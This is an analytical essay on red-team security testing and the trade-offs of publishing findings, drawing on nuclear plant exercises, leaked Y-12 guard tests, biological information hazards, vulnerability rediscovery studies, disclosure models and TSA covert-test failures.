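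| Sensitive Security Information | Information from transport security work whose release would harm transport security | People whom the transport security rules cover, if they have a need to know | Civil penalties, and disciplinary action for federal employees |
| Classified information | Information whose release could damage national security, at three levels: confidential, secret and top secret | People with a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know | Loss of clearance or job; up to ten years in prison for many offences under the Espionage Act |

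Safeguards Information is unclassified, but the law protects it almost as if it were classified. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2003 *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* puts the detailed characteristics of the mock attackers in this category. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport checkpoints, controls most Sensitive Security Information. Officials have a good deal of discretion in applying that label, and in a dispute over one airport report an inspector general complained that they had applied it too broadly. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the current rules for classifying national security information and keeps three levels that date from 1953. The Atomic Energy Act separately restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons.

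The same weakness can therefore fall under different laws at different sites. A gap in camera coverage would probably be Safeguards Information at a power reactor and Sensitive Security Information at an airport, and it might be classified at a weapons plant. When a private company such as a DNA supplier commissions its own red team, usually none of these categories applies, and the company has to rely on contracts to keep the findings secret.

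Access to all three categories requires a need to know as well as general trustworthiness. This matters for exercises because the guards at a sensitive site have usually passed a background check, which alone does not entitle them to see the plan for the next day's test.

### What the NRC keeps from the public

Keeping the NRC's exercise schedule secret mostly guards against outsiders. It does little to surprise the plant, which has weeks of notice. The NRC also invites the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, and state and local police to observe or take part, so quite a few people know the date. The agency says only that the schedule is sensitive, but the most likely reason is that a mock assault brings strangers and confusion to a nuclear site, which a real attacker might exploit.

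The agency has made exceptions. In 2003 it named Indian Point, near New York City, as a site for one of its pilot exercises but withheld the names of the others. Its annual report for 2025 named River Bend, in Louisiana, as a plant whose inspection had been delayed until early 2026. By the time the report came out, the exercise was over, so the date was of little use.

The law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to report to Congress on its exercises every year, in both classified and unclassified form. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2025 has a public part and a non-public enclosure. The public part gives totals for all security inspections, including the mock assaults. The 162 inspections produced 64 findings, two of them serious enough for stronger enforcement. The public part also breaks the findings down by subject, and 41 of the 61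 findings at power plants concerned computer security. The enclosure describes each finding. It is marked "Official Use Only—Security-Related Information", a label the NRC uses for sensitive material that is neither classified nor Safeguards Information.

This division lets Congress and the public see which kinds of weakness are common without learning where they are. For individual plants, the NRC's public summary shows whether a security finding was green, the lowest grade, or something worse, but it does not show which of the three worse grades applied or give details. This gives nearby residents some warning of a serious problem. It also gives attackers a hint about where to look, so releasing the summary is safest if the plant has already put temporary protection in place.

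### Keeping a live exercise safe

A mock assault could be dangerous if an armed guard mistook it for a real one, or if real attackers arrived while the guards were busy. The plant therefore keeps its normal guard force on duty throughout, and the participants fight with lasers and simulated explosives. Controllers can also interrupt the exercise for safety.

These precautions make the exercise somewhat less realistic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives plants advance notice partly so that they can organise two sets of officers and recruit controllers. An unannounced mock assault would measure the guards' alertness better, but few sponsors would accept the risk of sending people dressed as attackers towards guards carrying loaded weapons.

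Staffing two forces is also expensive. After September 11, 2001, the NRC suspended the exercises until February 2003 because plants were already at their highest level of alert and the agency did not think they could supply a second force without excessive overtime. In the summer and autumn of 2002, it held tabletop drills at seven sites instead. These drills required fewer people and put no one in danger.

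Defenders cause some of the hazards in tests on a bank's computers. An employee who believes that criminals are inside a payment system may shut it down, which would hurt customers as much as a real attack. The European Commission therefore requires the control team to assess the risks of the defenders' response as well as the testers' actions. The ECB adds that the bank should check beforehand that it can restore its systems from backups.

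Someone must also have the power to stop the test. The European Central Bank's (ECB) general framework gives that power to the control team, but for the largest banks, the ECB expects the team to agree a pause with the test manager, who works for the authority. The Commission's binding rules let the control team's leader suspend a test in exceptional circumstances. In an emergency, the leader's legal power matters most, because a payment system might fail before the team could consult the authority.

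### The spoiled test at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. In 2003 its guards won an exercise they were expected to lose in part. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) explains why the result was unreliable.

Live tests at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000 each, so the site simulated most attacks on a computer and checked a selection with real guards. On June 26, 2003, it staged four attacks to collect realistic data for its security plan. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but the guards won all four. The site's federal manager became suspicious and started an inquiry, then asked the inspector general for help.

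Investigators found that two participating members of the guard force had watched computer simulations of all four attacks the day before the exercise. Both denied that this had affected their actions or their instructions to others. But when the investigators watched the simulations themselves, they saw that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. Guards also told the investigators that the order of the targets, which was supposed to be secret, had spread through the lower ranks after the first attack. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General concluded that the results were "tainted" and that nobody should rely on them.

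When guards have advance knowledge of an exercise, a win is weak evidence that the guard force is strong. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a strong force would defeat a certain attack 90% of the time and a weak one 20%. If a manager begins with even odds on which kind the site has, a win without advance knowledge raises the probability of a strong force from 50% to 82%. If advance knowledge lets the strong force win 95% of the time and the weak one 80%, a win raises that probability only to 54%. A loss despite advance knowledge would still be informative, raising the probability of a weak force from 50% to 80%.

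The live test was meant to check the simulations, but the leak left the site with two predicted defeats and no reliable evidence against them. Y-12's defences weren't necessarily poor, since the simulations might have been too pessimistic and the guards might have won without the leak. The manager noticed the problem only because someone had recorded a prediction. If the computer had forecast four wins, the leak would probably have gone undetected. A sponsor can easily copy this safeguard by writing down the expected result before each exercise, although a surprising win can also be genuine.

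### Older allegations

The investigators then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at Oak Ridge. Several described a pattern going back to the mid-1980s, in which guards learned beforehand which building and wall the attackers would approach, what their target was, and whether they would create a diversion. Some said that managers had swapped in their best-prepared guards or held extra ones in reserve, and that guards had tampered with the laser equipment so that it would not register hits.

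This evidence is weaker than the evidence about June 2003. Nobody could produce documents to support or refute it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the company that had supplied the guards since 2000, denied passing on secret information. They said the company trained guards to defend the most vulnerable places, which were also the focus of the tests, so a guard might wrongly infer a leak. That could account for some of the stories about targets, but not for tampering with equipment. A Wackenhut official had also acknowledged that reserve guards were used in the past, though the company said it had since stopped using them. The inspector general found the testimony credible and compelling, and recommended that the site check whether its earlier judgements about the guards still held.

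Wackenhut both helped plan the tests and supplied the guards who took them. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General asked the department to consider whether one contractor should do both, and to separate planners from participants more strictly. The department's nuclear weapons agency agreed with the recommendations. The NRC now faces the same question as it prepares to let plants run their own exercises.

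### A second leak at Y-12

Nine years after the spoiled exercise, Y-12 guards obtained another test in advance. After intruders breached the site in July 2012, the Department of Energy sent inspectors to examine its security. The department's Office of Inspector General reported in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) that on the night of August 29 an inspector found a copy of a written test, with the answers, in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. Guards were due to take the test the next day.

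The inspectors had sent the test by encrypted email to "trusted agents", people who receive exercise material early to check it for accuracy or safety. The federal security official at the site did not think commenting on it was his job, so the task fell to the contractor that operated Y-12. A manager there forwarded the test to the guard company for comments, and an officer at that company sent it to shift captains as a study aid. From them it reached lieutenants and ordinary guards. The officer's email advised against leaving the questions lying around or letting a guard hold them during an audit.

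The guard company's staff all denied intending to cheat. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General had no direct evidence against them but doubted their account, partly because the document was clearly marked as a test. The inspectors rewrote the questions before anyone took the test, so this time the leak did not affect the results.

The encryption had worked as designed, and every early recipient had a plausible professional reason to open the file. Afterwards, the inspectors began sending test material in emails that recipients had to acknowledge and could not forward, and in at least one case they checked the questions in person. The inspector general also wanted knowledgeable federal officials to do more of the checking. The weapons agency disagreed that weak federal oversight had contributed to the leak and blamed a contractor official's abuse of the trusted-agent system.

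## The case for withholding results

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withholds the details of any security finding worse than green so that possible adversaries do not learn where a plant is vulnerable. Most others who favour secrecy reason the same way, and few of them deny that publication also helps defenders. Whether secrecy does more good than harm depends largely on how much attackers gain from publication that they would not soon have had anyway.

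### Why a finding may help attackers more

A defender has to secure every route into a site because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a red team reports twenty weaknesses and the owner repairs nineteen. An attacker who has read the report can go straight to the twentieth. Without the report, the attacker would have to search for it and might get caught.

Bostrom uses the term "enemy hazard" for the danger that an opponent becomes stronger by learning something. His simplest example is a burglar who knows where the money is and when the owner will be home. He adds that defenders can create this hazard themselves, as when a country's military research leaks and an enemy uses the resulting inventions against it. A red-team report is a clear case because it may be the first written record of a weakness.

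An attacker keeps this advantage until the owner repairs the weakness. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the patch to every customer over the internet, but industrial equipment takes longer to update. RAND, an American research organisation, found in a study of the cost of maintaining cyber weapons that minor software updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones but every 178 days for industrial control systems.

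Physical weaknesses can take much longer to fix than software flaws. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe a computer-security researcher who in 2003 published a flaw in the master-key systems used in many large buildings. The researcher acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective remedy except to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

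Some dangers have no fix. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities, but no better able to protect their own. Most weaknesses at a reactor can be permanently repaired, and extra guards can cover the gap in the meantime.

Facts that are harmless on their own may also be dangerous together. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous biological project to a puzzle. Publishing one piece does little harm while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. That piece might be a general technique or a laboratory skill rather than an experimental result. At a guarded site, a reviewer might clear three documents separately without noticing what a reader could work out from all three together.

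Without a limit, the puzzle argument could justify withholding even the plant's address, since almost any fact could be a piece of some puzzle. Lewis and colleagues limit the argument by counting information as highly hazardous only if it would let people do significantly more harm than they could with what is already widely available.

Publication is also irreversible, because nobody can recall a report that strangers have copied, whereas an owner who wrongly withholds one can release it later. A judgement that release is safe can also become wrong over time. In *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give the example of the smallpox genome, which scientists put online before anyone could build a virus from its sequence. The danger grew as DNA synthesis became cheap.

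This is a good reason to wait when the stakes are high and the facts unclear. Lewis and colleagues agree that uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. But withholding can also do permanent harm if people die because secrecy delayed a treatment or a repair.

### Mousepox and botulinum toxin

Biologists have argued over whether to publish real results that could be misused. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people worried that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine in a similar way.

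According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government decided that publishing was safer, largely because another laboratory might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could create. Critics thought the information could only do harm. Some experts thought the paper had helped the field, because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs against smallpox.

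A second Australian group argued that the result was predictable, so the researchers should never have done the experiment. If so, publication helped skilled attackers less than it seemed to and gave defenders less of a warning. It might still have helped an attacker who lacked the skill to predict the result. Lewis and colleagues think the case for disclosure needed to be strong, because the worst outcome was a vaccine-resistant smallpox epidemic that threatened civilisation.

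Secrecy worked out badly in the botulinum case. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin, which they said existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they left the genetic sequence out of their papers, because no treatment existed and the sequence might have helped someone make the toxin. This decision, though it looked responsible, left very few laboratories able to work on a treatment.

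When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin resembled a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Secrecy had protected the world from a much smaller danger than the researchers believed, and had probably delayed this discovery. The worst plausible outcome was also less severe than with smallpox, since even state weapons programmes had struggled to spread such toxins widely. Lewis and colleagues conclude that at least limited disclosure may have been better. However, other laboratories corrected the error after receiving samples, so the case is weak evidence for telling everyone.

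A red team could make the same mistake. If it reports that a defence has failed and only a few people are allowed to see the evidence, nobody else can check whether the test was faulty. The owner might then spend years keeping a weakness secret when it doesn't exist.

Lewis and colleagues also warn against deciding on secrecy late, because a public quarrel over a result is an attention hazard. Even general expressions of concern can be attention hazards. By their account, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. A sponsor should therefore decide before the exercise begins who will see the findings.

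### When several groups hold the same finding

Secrecy is harder to maintain when many people can break it. Suppose ten groups have discovered the same weakness and releasing it would do more harm than good. If each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release safe, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases the finding is about 65%. Whether the finding stays secret therefore depends on the most optimistic group, even though all ten mean well.

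Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value, V, plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors and V is negative, an agent wrongly thinks the action worthwhile with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With normally distributed errors and a true value one standard deviation below zero, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time, and at least one of four agents does so about 50% of the time.

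Both calculations assume that errors are independent. Real groups read the same papers and consult the same advisers, so they probably tend to make the same mistakes. If the ten groups always erred together, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 10%. The true figure for most fields is presumably between 10% and 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. One is for the groups to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, although sharing a dangerous finding may itself leak it. Another is for each group to allow for the curse by asking what it would believe if it were the most optimistic of all. A careful bidder at an auction does something similar, knowing that the winner has often overestimated the item's value. In one version of the model, an agent acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but each of four agents should wait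 for an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero.

The third remedy is to let the group decide, by following existing laws, holding a majority vote, or having each member act on an honest guess at how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar the next year could agree on guidelines.

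For professional red teams, the curse matters most when the weakness is in something that many outsiders can test, such as DNA-screening software or a public AI model. It matters much less at a nuclear plant, where a few people under legal restrictions hold the report. The more likely problem there is the reverse, that one person wrongly blocks release. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same logic applies when any one party can block an action. If five officials must each approve a release that would be right, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it, again assuming independent errors. The curse is therefore an argument for deciding together, and it favours secrecy only where people can publish on their own.

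The historical record may not support the principle either. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many important advances came from people who defied their peers. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, takes up this concession.

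Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have done more good in the past because it offset excessive deference to authority. Neither answer is conclusive without a count of the successes and failures. But a leaked weakness at a virus laboratory could do far more damage than most acts of dissent, so even a good average record of acting alone would not be very reassuring.

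### What attackers would have anyway

Secrecy only protects a system if attackers lack the information and could use it. Shevlane and Dafoe divide this question into factors, some of which concern attackers and some defenders. Put in terms of a red-team finding, they look roughly like this:

| Question | Answer that favours withholding | Answer that favours publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find the weakness themselves, or hear of it from other attackers? | Probably not | Yes, and soon |
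| Could attackers use it? | Yes, with little else | Only with rare skills or equipment |
| Would defenders learn anything new? | No, they already know | Yes |
| Would more people work on a solution? | Few or none | Many |
| Does an effective solution exist? | No | Yes |
| How would the solution reach everyone who needs it? | Slowly, site by site | Quickly, from one place |

Shevlane and Dafoe infer that the attackers who gain most from publication are in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A foreign intelligence service may already have the finding, and a lone amateur may not understand it. The size of the zone depends on what an author releases. A general insight mostly helps experts who were already close to it, whereas a ready-made tool helps people with little skill.

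Lewis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering how many attackers there are and how skilled they are. If the likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, defenders can share easily discovered weaknesses fairly freely, because those states probably know them already. If the likely attackers are many and unskilled, publishing even an easily discovered weakness may help them, because most would never find it alone. Whether a finding is safe to publish could therefore depend on who the likely attackers are.

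Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers decide whether to publish by asking what rule they would want the whole field to follow. They would exclude the common argument that somebody else will soon publish anyway, since ten groups could each publish on the grounds that the other nine will. Their reasoning is convincing when the groups can coordinate. If they can't, and another group will publish next month, withholding the finding protects the system for a month at most. Shevlane and Dafoe do consider whether attackers would discover it themselves.

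They also cite work by Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel on when governments should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in commercial nuclear plants. Shapiro and Siegel concluded that the effect on security depends on how likely attackers are to know the information already, and on how well the government can use openness to get weaknesses fixed. Researchers could investigate both questions for a particular kind of finding.

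After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies removed many maps and images from public view in case terrorists used them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the US Geological Survey, which produce such data, asked RAND how useful it would be to an attacker. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) describes how the RAND team searched more than 5,000 federal web pages and chose the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to show critical sites. The team then looked for similar information in more than 300 sources outside the federal government.

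RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) reports that fewer than 6% of the 629 datasets it covers looked useful to an attacker. Only four, fewer than 1%, were both useful and unique, and the agencies had already withdrawn them. None of the 629 was essential to an attack. In place of most of the others, an attacker could have used a textbook, a street map or a trade journal, or visited the site.

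This result counts against broad secrecy, but it doesn't show that red-team findings are safe to publish. Baker and colleagues distinguish choosing a target, for which public information is abundant, from planning the attack, which requires current details of the site's interior, vulnerabilities and security practices. Those details are scarce, and a red team's report supplies them. The study therefore suggests that an owner may gain a lot by withholding how a red team defeated a plant's guards, though little by hiding the plant's location.

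The evidence is limited because analysts judged what attackers would find useful and did not observe any attackers using it. Baker and colleagues did not rule out that somebody could exploit public data, and the range of data available has changed since 2004. Their percentages have dated more than their method, which is to ask whether the information is useful, whether it is available elsewhere, and whether the security gained by restricting it outweighs the loss to everyone else who needs it.

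### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The most direct measure of what secrecy achieves is the rate of rediscovery, meaning how often someone else independently finds the same weakness. Secrecy can protect a system for years if rediscovery is rare, but if it is common, attackers may know about the weakness while everyone else does not. The best-known numbers come from two 2017 studies of software.

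The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon) covers zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Its data include 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws, dating from 2002 to 2016. The researchers got the exploits from a group they called BUSBY and checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. According to CyberScoop, the share was 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

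The figures suggest that a well-hidden flaw can stay hidden for a long time. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset was small and possibly unusual, and that how often flaws become public is not quite what critics of government secrecy most want to know. The count would miss an enemy who found a flaw and quietly used it, so the true rate of rediscovery is probably higher than the measured one, by an unknown amount.

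The other study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), examined a larger and more ordinary collection of more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A flaw counted as rediscovered when two different parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

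These October figures replaced higher ones from July, which were withdrawn. Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* gave the earlier estimate that independent parties found 15% to 20% of flaws at least twice within a year. The first version also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. While revising the paper, Herr and colleagues found that some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were automatic duplicates or repeat reports from one person. They removed these, along with a thought experiment about intelligence agencies.

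The 12.7% is the share of the whole collection that two parties reported, not a yearly rate, so it isn't directly comparable with RAND's 5.7%. The two collections also differ in ways that would affect the result. Many people search popular browsers for the same flaws, often for a reward, which makes duplicates likely. However, quick repairs keep the count down, because there is little left to rediscover once the maker has fixed a flaw. A skilled group had turned BUSBY's flaws into working exploits, and those flaws may have been unusually hard to find.

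Neither study provides much evidence about reactors or airports. Far fewer people look for gaps in a plant's defences than for flaws in a browser, and they can't do it from home. But every guard at the plant could notice a gap.

### A weakness that takes five years to repair

A slow repair shows the effect of the yearly rate most clearly. Suppose an owner needs five years to repair a weakness, and the chance that someone else finds it is the same every year. At 6% a year, close to RAND's figure for the first year, the chance that someone finds it before the repair is 1 − 0.94^5, or 27%. At 40% a year, it is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%. The 40% yearly rate is hypothetical, and RAND's 40% figure doesn't support it because that figure covers 14 years.

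A constant rate of 6% a year may even be too high over long periods. At a steady 5.7% a year, other people would have found 56% of BUSBY's flaws after 14 years, but the measured share was 40%. Perhaps the easiest flaws were found first. A steady rate of about 3.6% a year would fit the 40%, and it gives a 17% chance of rediscovery over five years.

The two leak rates can also be compared by how long attackers would know about the weakness before it is repaired. If the repair takes five years and the owner publishes on the first day, attackers have all five years. If the owner keeps quiet, attackers have an average of about eight months at the 6% rate and 3.2 years at the 40% rate. Secrecy therefore shortens that time by nearly two years on average even at the 40% rate, where the 92% chance of a leak makes it look almost useless.

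Publishing could still be better if it led the owner to cut the repair time from five years to less than eight months at the lower rate, or to less than 3.2 years at the higher one. The case for publishing depends on whether owners respond to publicity in this way. The calculation also assumes that every attacker reads the report at once, which overstates the risk of publishing, and that everyone who rediscovers the weakness is hostile, which overstates the risk of secrecy.

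AI has made the yearly rate more uncertain. The data in both studies end by 2017, before AI models were much use for finding software flaws. When many people can search the same code with little effort, more of them should find the same flaw, especially if they use the same few models. That would weaken the case for keeping a software flaw secret for years. But AI can also help an unskilled attacker turn a short description into a working attack, which makes publication more dangerous. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, AI moves the whole Goldilocks zone towards less skilled people.

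For software, 6% is probably too low today, and an owner should not rely on it when planning to keep a flaw secret for five years. The old rate may be less misleading for a blind spot in a camera system or a badly placed guard post, which an AI model can't easily examine from a distance.

Better records would help, since the RAND study of cyber-weapon costs found that public data on software flaws often lack the precise dates needed to calculate a yearly rate. For each finding, an owner or regulator could record when the red team made it, when the repair was complete, and whether anyone else found it in between. Pooling these records by type of system would give separate rates for screening software, computer networks and physical defences. Comparing them with records of similar published weaknesses would show how much sooner attacks come when a weakness is published.

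Such records would still miss any enemy who finds a weakness and keeps it secret. An owner could partly address this by hiring two red teams to attack the same system without seeing each other's work. Suppose the first finds 20 weaknesses, the second finds 15, and six are on both lists. The second team has rediscovered 30% of the first team's findings. If all the weaknesses were equally easy to find, the owner could also use the overlap to estimate a total of about 50 (20 × 15 ÷ 6), of which the teams had found 29.

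A small overlap would support secrecy, because another attacker of similar skill would probably miss any particular finding. If the overlap is large, keeping the report secret protects little, and the owner should put the effort into repairs. Two professional teams with similar training would probably share more findings with each other than with a real attacker, so the 30% is best read as a high estimate of the overlap with an attacker who spends the same time looking.

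## The case for publishing results

Publishing a finding saves attackers the work of looking for it, so it improves security only if it changes what other people do. Above all, it has to make owners repair weaknesses much sooner than they would if the findings stayed secret. Supporters of publication think this is realistic, and they doubt that some owners would ever finish a slow repair without outside scrutiny.

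### What publicity is supposed to do

The main argument for publishing is that it gives managers a reason to make repairs that come out of their own budget but mostly benefit the public. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a $10 million repair would prevent an attack that has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the public $5 billion. The repair is worth $50 million to the public, but the agency's managers lose $10 million from their budget, and there is a 99% chance that the attack would never have happened anyway. While the weakness stays secret, they lose almost nothing by delaying the repair. Once it is public, they have something to lose immediately if they delay.

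Publication also lets owners of similar systems learn from the results. A weakness at one airport may exist at hundreds of others, and a DNA supplier that hears how a competitor's screening failed can check its own. A regulator can pass on some of this privately, as the ECB does with anonymised lessons from banks, but only to the people it thinks to include.

Publishing results also lets outsiders examine the test itself. The botulinum error lasted until other laboratories received samples, and a red team's mistake could last as long if nobody else sees the evidence. A test can be too easy, and the organisation that runs it has little reason to notice because easy tests produce good results.

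Officials may also withhold a report to avoid embarrassment. The public cannot tell whether they are protecting passengers or their own careers, so it has to trust the people with the strongest motive to hide the report.

These arguments call for publishing different kinds of information. To put pressure on an owner to repair a weakness, the public needs to know only the test's outcome and that the weakness is still open. To check a test, outsiders need to know its method, such as how the red team chose its targets and whether the defenders knew the test was coming. Only owners of similar systems need the details of the weakness, and they could often receive these privately. Much of the case for openness is therefore compatible with keeping the most dangerous material secret.

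### Swire's model

Computer-security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while wartime posters warned that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to reconcile the two slogans in a 2004 paper, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. He argued that each is right under its own assumptions. His model compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

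| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | "Public domain": little depends on the choice | "Open source": disclose |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | "Military": keep secret | "Information sharing": a hard case, often settled by telling selected defenders |

The open-source argument for publishing assumes that attackers learn little they didn't already know, that disclosure prompts the designers to improve the system, and that it prompts other users to protect themselves. All three assumptions are false in the military case.

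Swire then asked why computer security so often fits the open-source case while physical security so often fits the military one. He answered that hiding a defence works best against a first attack. How long the benefit lasts depends on five things: how well the hidden feature stops that first attack, how many attacks there are, how much an attacker learns from each, how freely attackers talk to one another, and how easily the defender can change the defence between attacks.

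Secrecy protects a system much less when it is attacked often. If each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing a hidden weakness, and attackers share what they learn, the weakness has an 86% chance of staying hidden after three attempts and a 0.6% chance after a hundred. Hackers can probe a popular program thousands of times from home at little risk. An armed group would probably get only one attempt at a reactor, and its members might die before they could share what they learned.

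By this reasoning, the details of a failed force-on-force exercise fit the military case, while a flaw in widely used DNA-screening software is closer to the open-source case. Airport checkpoints are harder to classify because real attacks on them are rare, but millions of people walk through them and see how they work.

Swire's 2004 model leaves out incentives, which he took up in a later paper. Incentives affect whether the second assumption of the open-source case, that disclosure prompts repair, holds. It is plausible for a software company whose customers can leave, but passengers can't choose a different agency to screen them. Publicity can make the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) repair something only by working through Congress, the press or the agency's own superiors.

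### Shapiro and Siegel's model

In *Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2010), the work on counterterrorism that Shevlane and Dafoe cite, Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel used game theory to study the government's decision about whether to publish a weakness, taking into account the chance of repair. Publishing may alert terrorists who don't already know of the weakness. But secrecy isn't automatically the cautious choice, because publishing may also help the government get the weakness fixed, especially when the repair depends on people it can't command, such as private companies.

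A simpler calculation, which leaves out the strategic moves in their game, shows how the two effects trade off. Let *k* be the probability that attackers know of the weakness even if the government doesn't publish it, and let *r* be the share of the danger that repairs remove if it does. If nobody makes repairs in secret, the remaining danger is proportional to *k* under secrecy and to 1 − *r* under publication, so publishing is safer when *r* is greater than 1 − *k*. Repairs must then remove more than 20% of the danger if attackers have an 80% chance of already knowing, and more than 90% if they have a 10% chance.

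Assuming that nobody repairs anything in secret makes publishing look safer than it is. If secret repairs would remove a share *s* of the danger, publishing is safer only when *r* is greater than 1 − *k*(1 − *s*). With *k* at 80%, the threshold for *r* rises from 20% to 60% if secret repairs would remove half the danger, and to 92% if they would remove nine-tenths.

The dispute therefore depends heavily on *s*, which is a matter of fact. If owners usually repair the weaknesses that red teams find, publishing the results adds little and still helps attackers. If owners leave those weaknesses unrepaired for years, secrecy mostly helps them persist. American airports have the longest public record on this question, largely because their secret test results keep becoming public.

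### Airport tests before and after September 11

After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration, which then oversaw airport security, set up a red team to test it covertly. Bogdan Dzakovic, who became one of the team's leaders in 1995, later told the commission investigating the September 11 attacks that the team had beaten security about 90% of the time. He said that managers ignored the results and discouraged the team from returning to airports that had done badly.

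Dzakovic took his complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures, only after the attacks. In 2003, the resulting investigation confirmed that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and so endangered the public, but it did not substantiate his charge that managers had deliberately suppressed the findings. The distinction hardly matters for fixing security flaws, because they go unrepaired whether managers suppress a report or neglect it.

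In September 2026, 25 years after the September 11 attacks, CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* reported a former FAA special agent's argument that the attacks should never have happened, because the government knew of the vulnerabilities. This argument goes further than the evidence, since the hijackers are thought to have carried small knives that the rules then allowed, and better detection of forbidden items might not have stopped them. The FAA's record is good evidence that vulnerabilities kept secret went unfixed, but weaker evidence that fixing them would have prevented the attacks.

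Congress created TSA two months later to take over the checkpoints, but the people being tested could still undermine the tests. In 2009 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, reported that a message on an internal TSA network had alerted airport staff to covert tests and described the testers. According to Defense Daily, a TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that it had compromised his tests. Anyone who relied on results from that period without knowing about the message would have overestimated the screeners.

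### The leak of 2015

On June 1, 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the inspector general's office had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The screeners' failure rate was 96%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 99%, which accounts only for chance. Investigators who design their tests around suspected weaknesses will succeed more often than a typical smuggler, so the figure doesn't estimate the share of real weapons that get through.

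The leak quickly led to changes at TSA. The Washington Times (2015) reported that September that Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had reassigned TSA's acting head and demanded new screening procedures. Peter Neffenger, the new administrator, had officers and managers retrained on the specific failures. He also stopped TSA from randomly sending unvetted passengers through the faster screening lanes. TSA asked to cancel a planned cut of about 600 security staff. Neffenger blamed the agency's "disproportionate focus on speed and efficiency".

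TSA already knew about the failures, which strengthens the advocates' case for openness. According to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Inspector General John Roth told a House subcommittee that the results had not surprised the agency because its own covert tests had shown much the same. TSA's checkpoints still failed even though the agency had the information, the authority and the opportunity to act on it quietly.

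But the department told ABC that Johnson had ordered improvements as soon as he learned of the inspector general's first findings, before the story broke. The retraining might therefore have happened without any publicity, although the removal of a leader on the day the story broke looks more like a response to the headlines.

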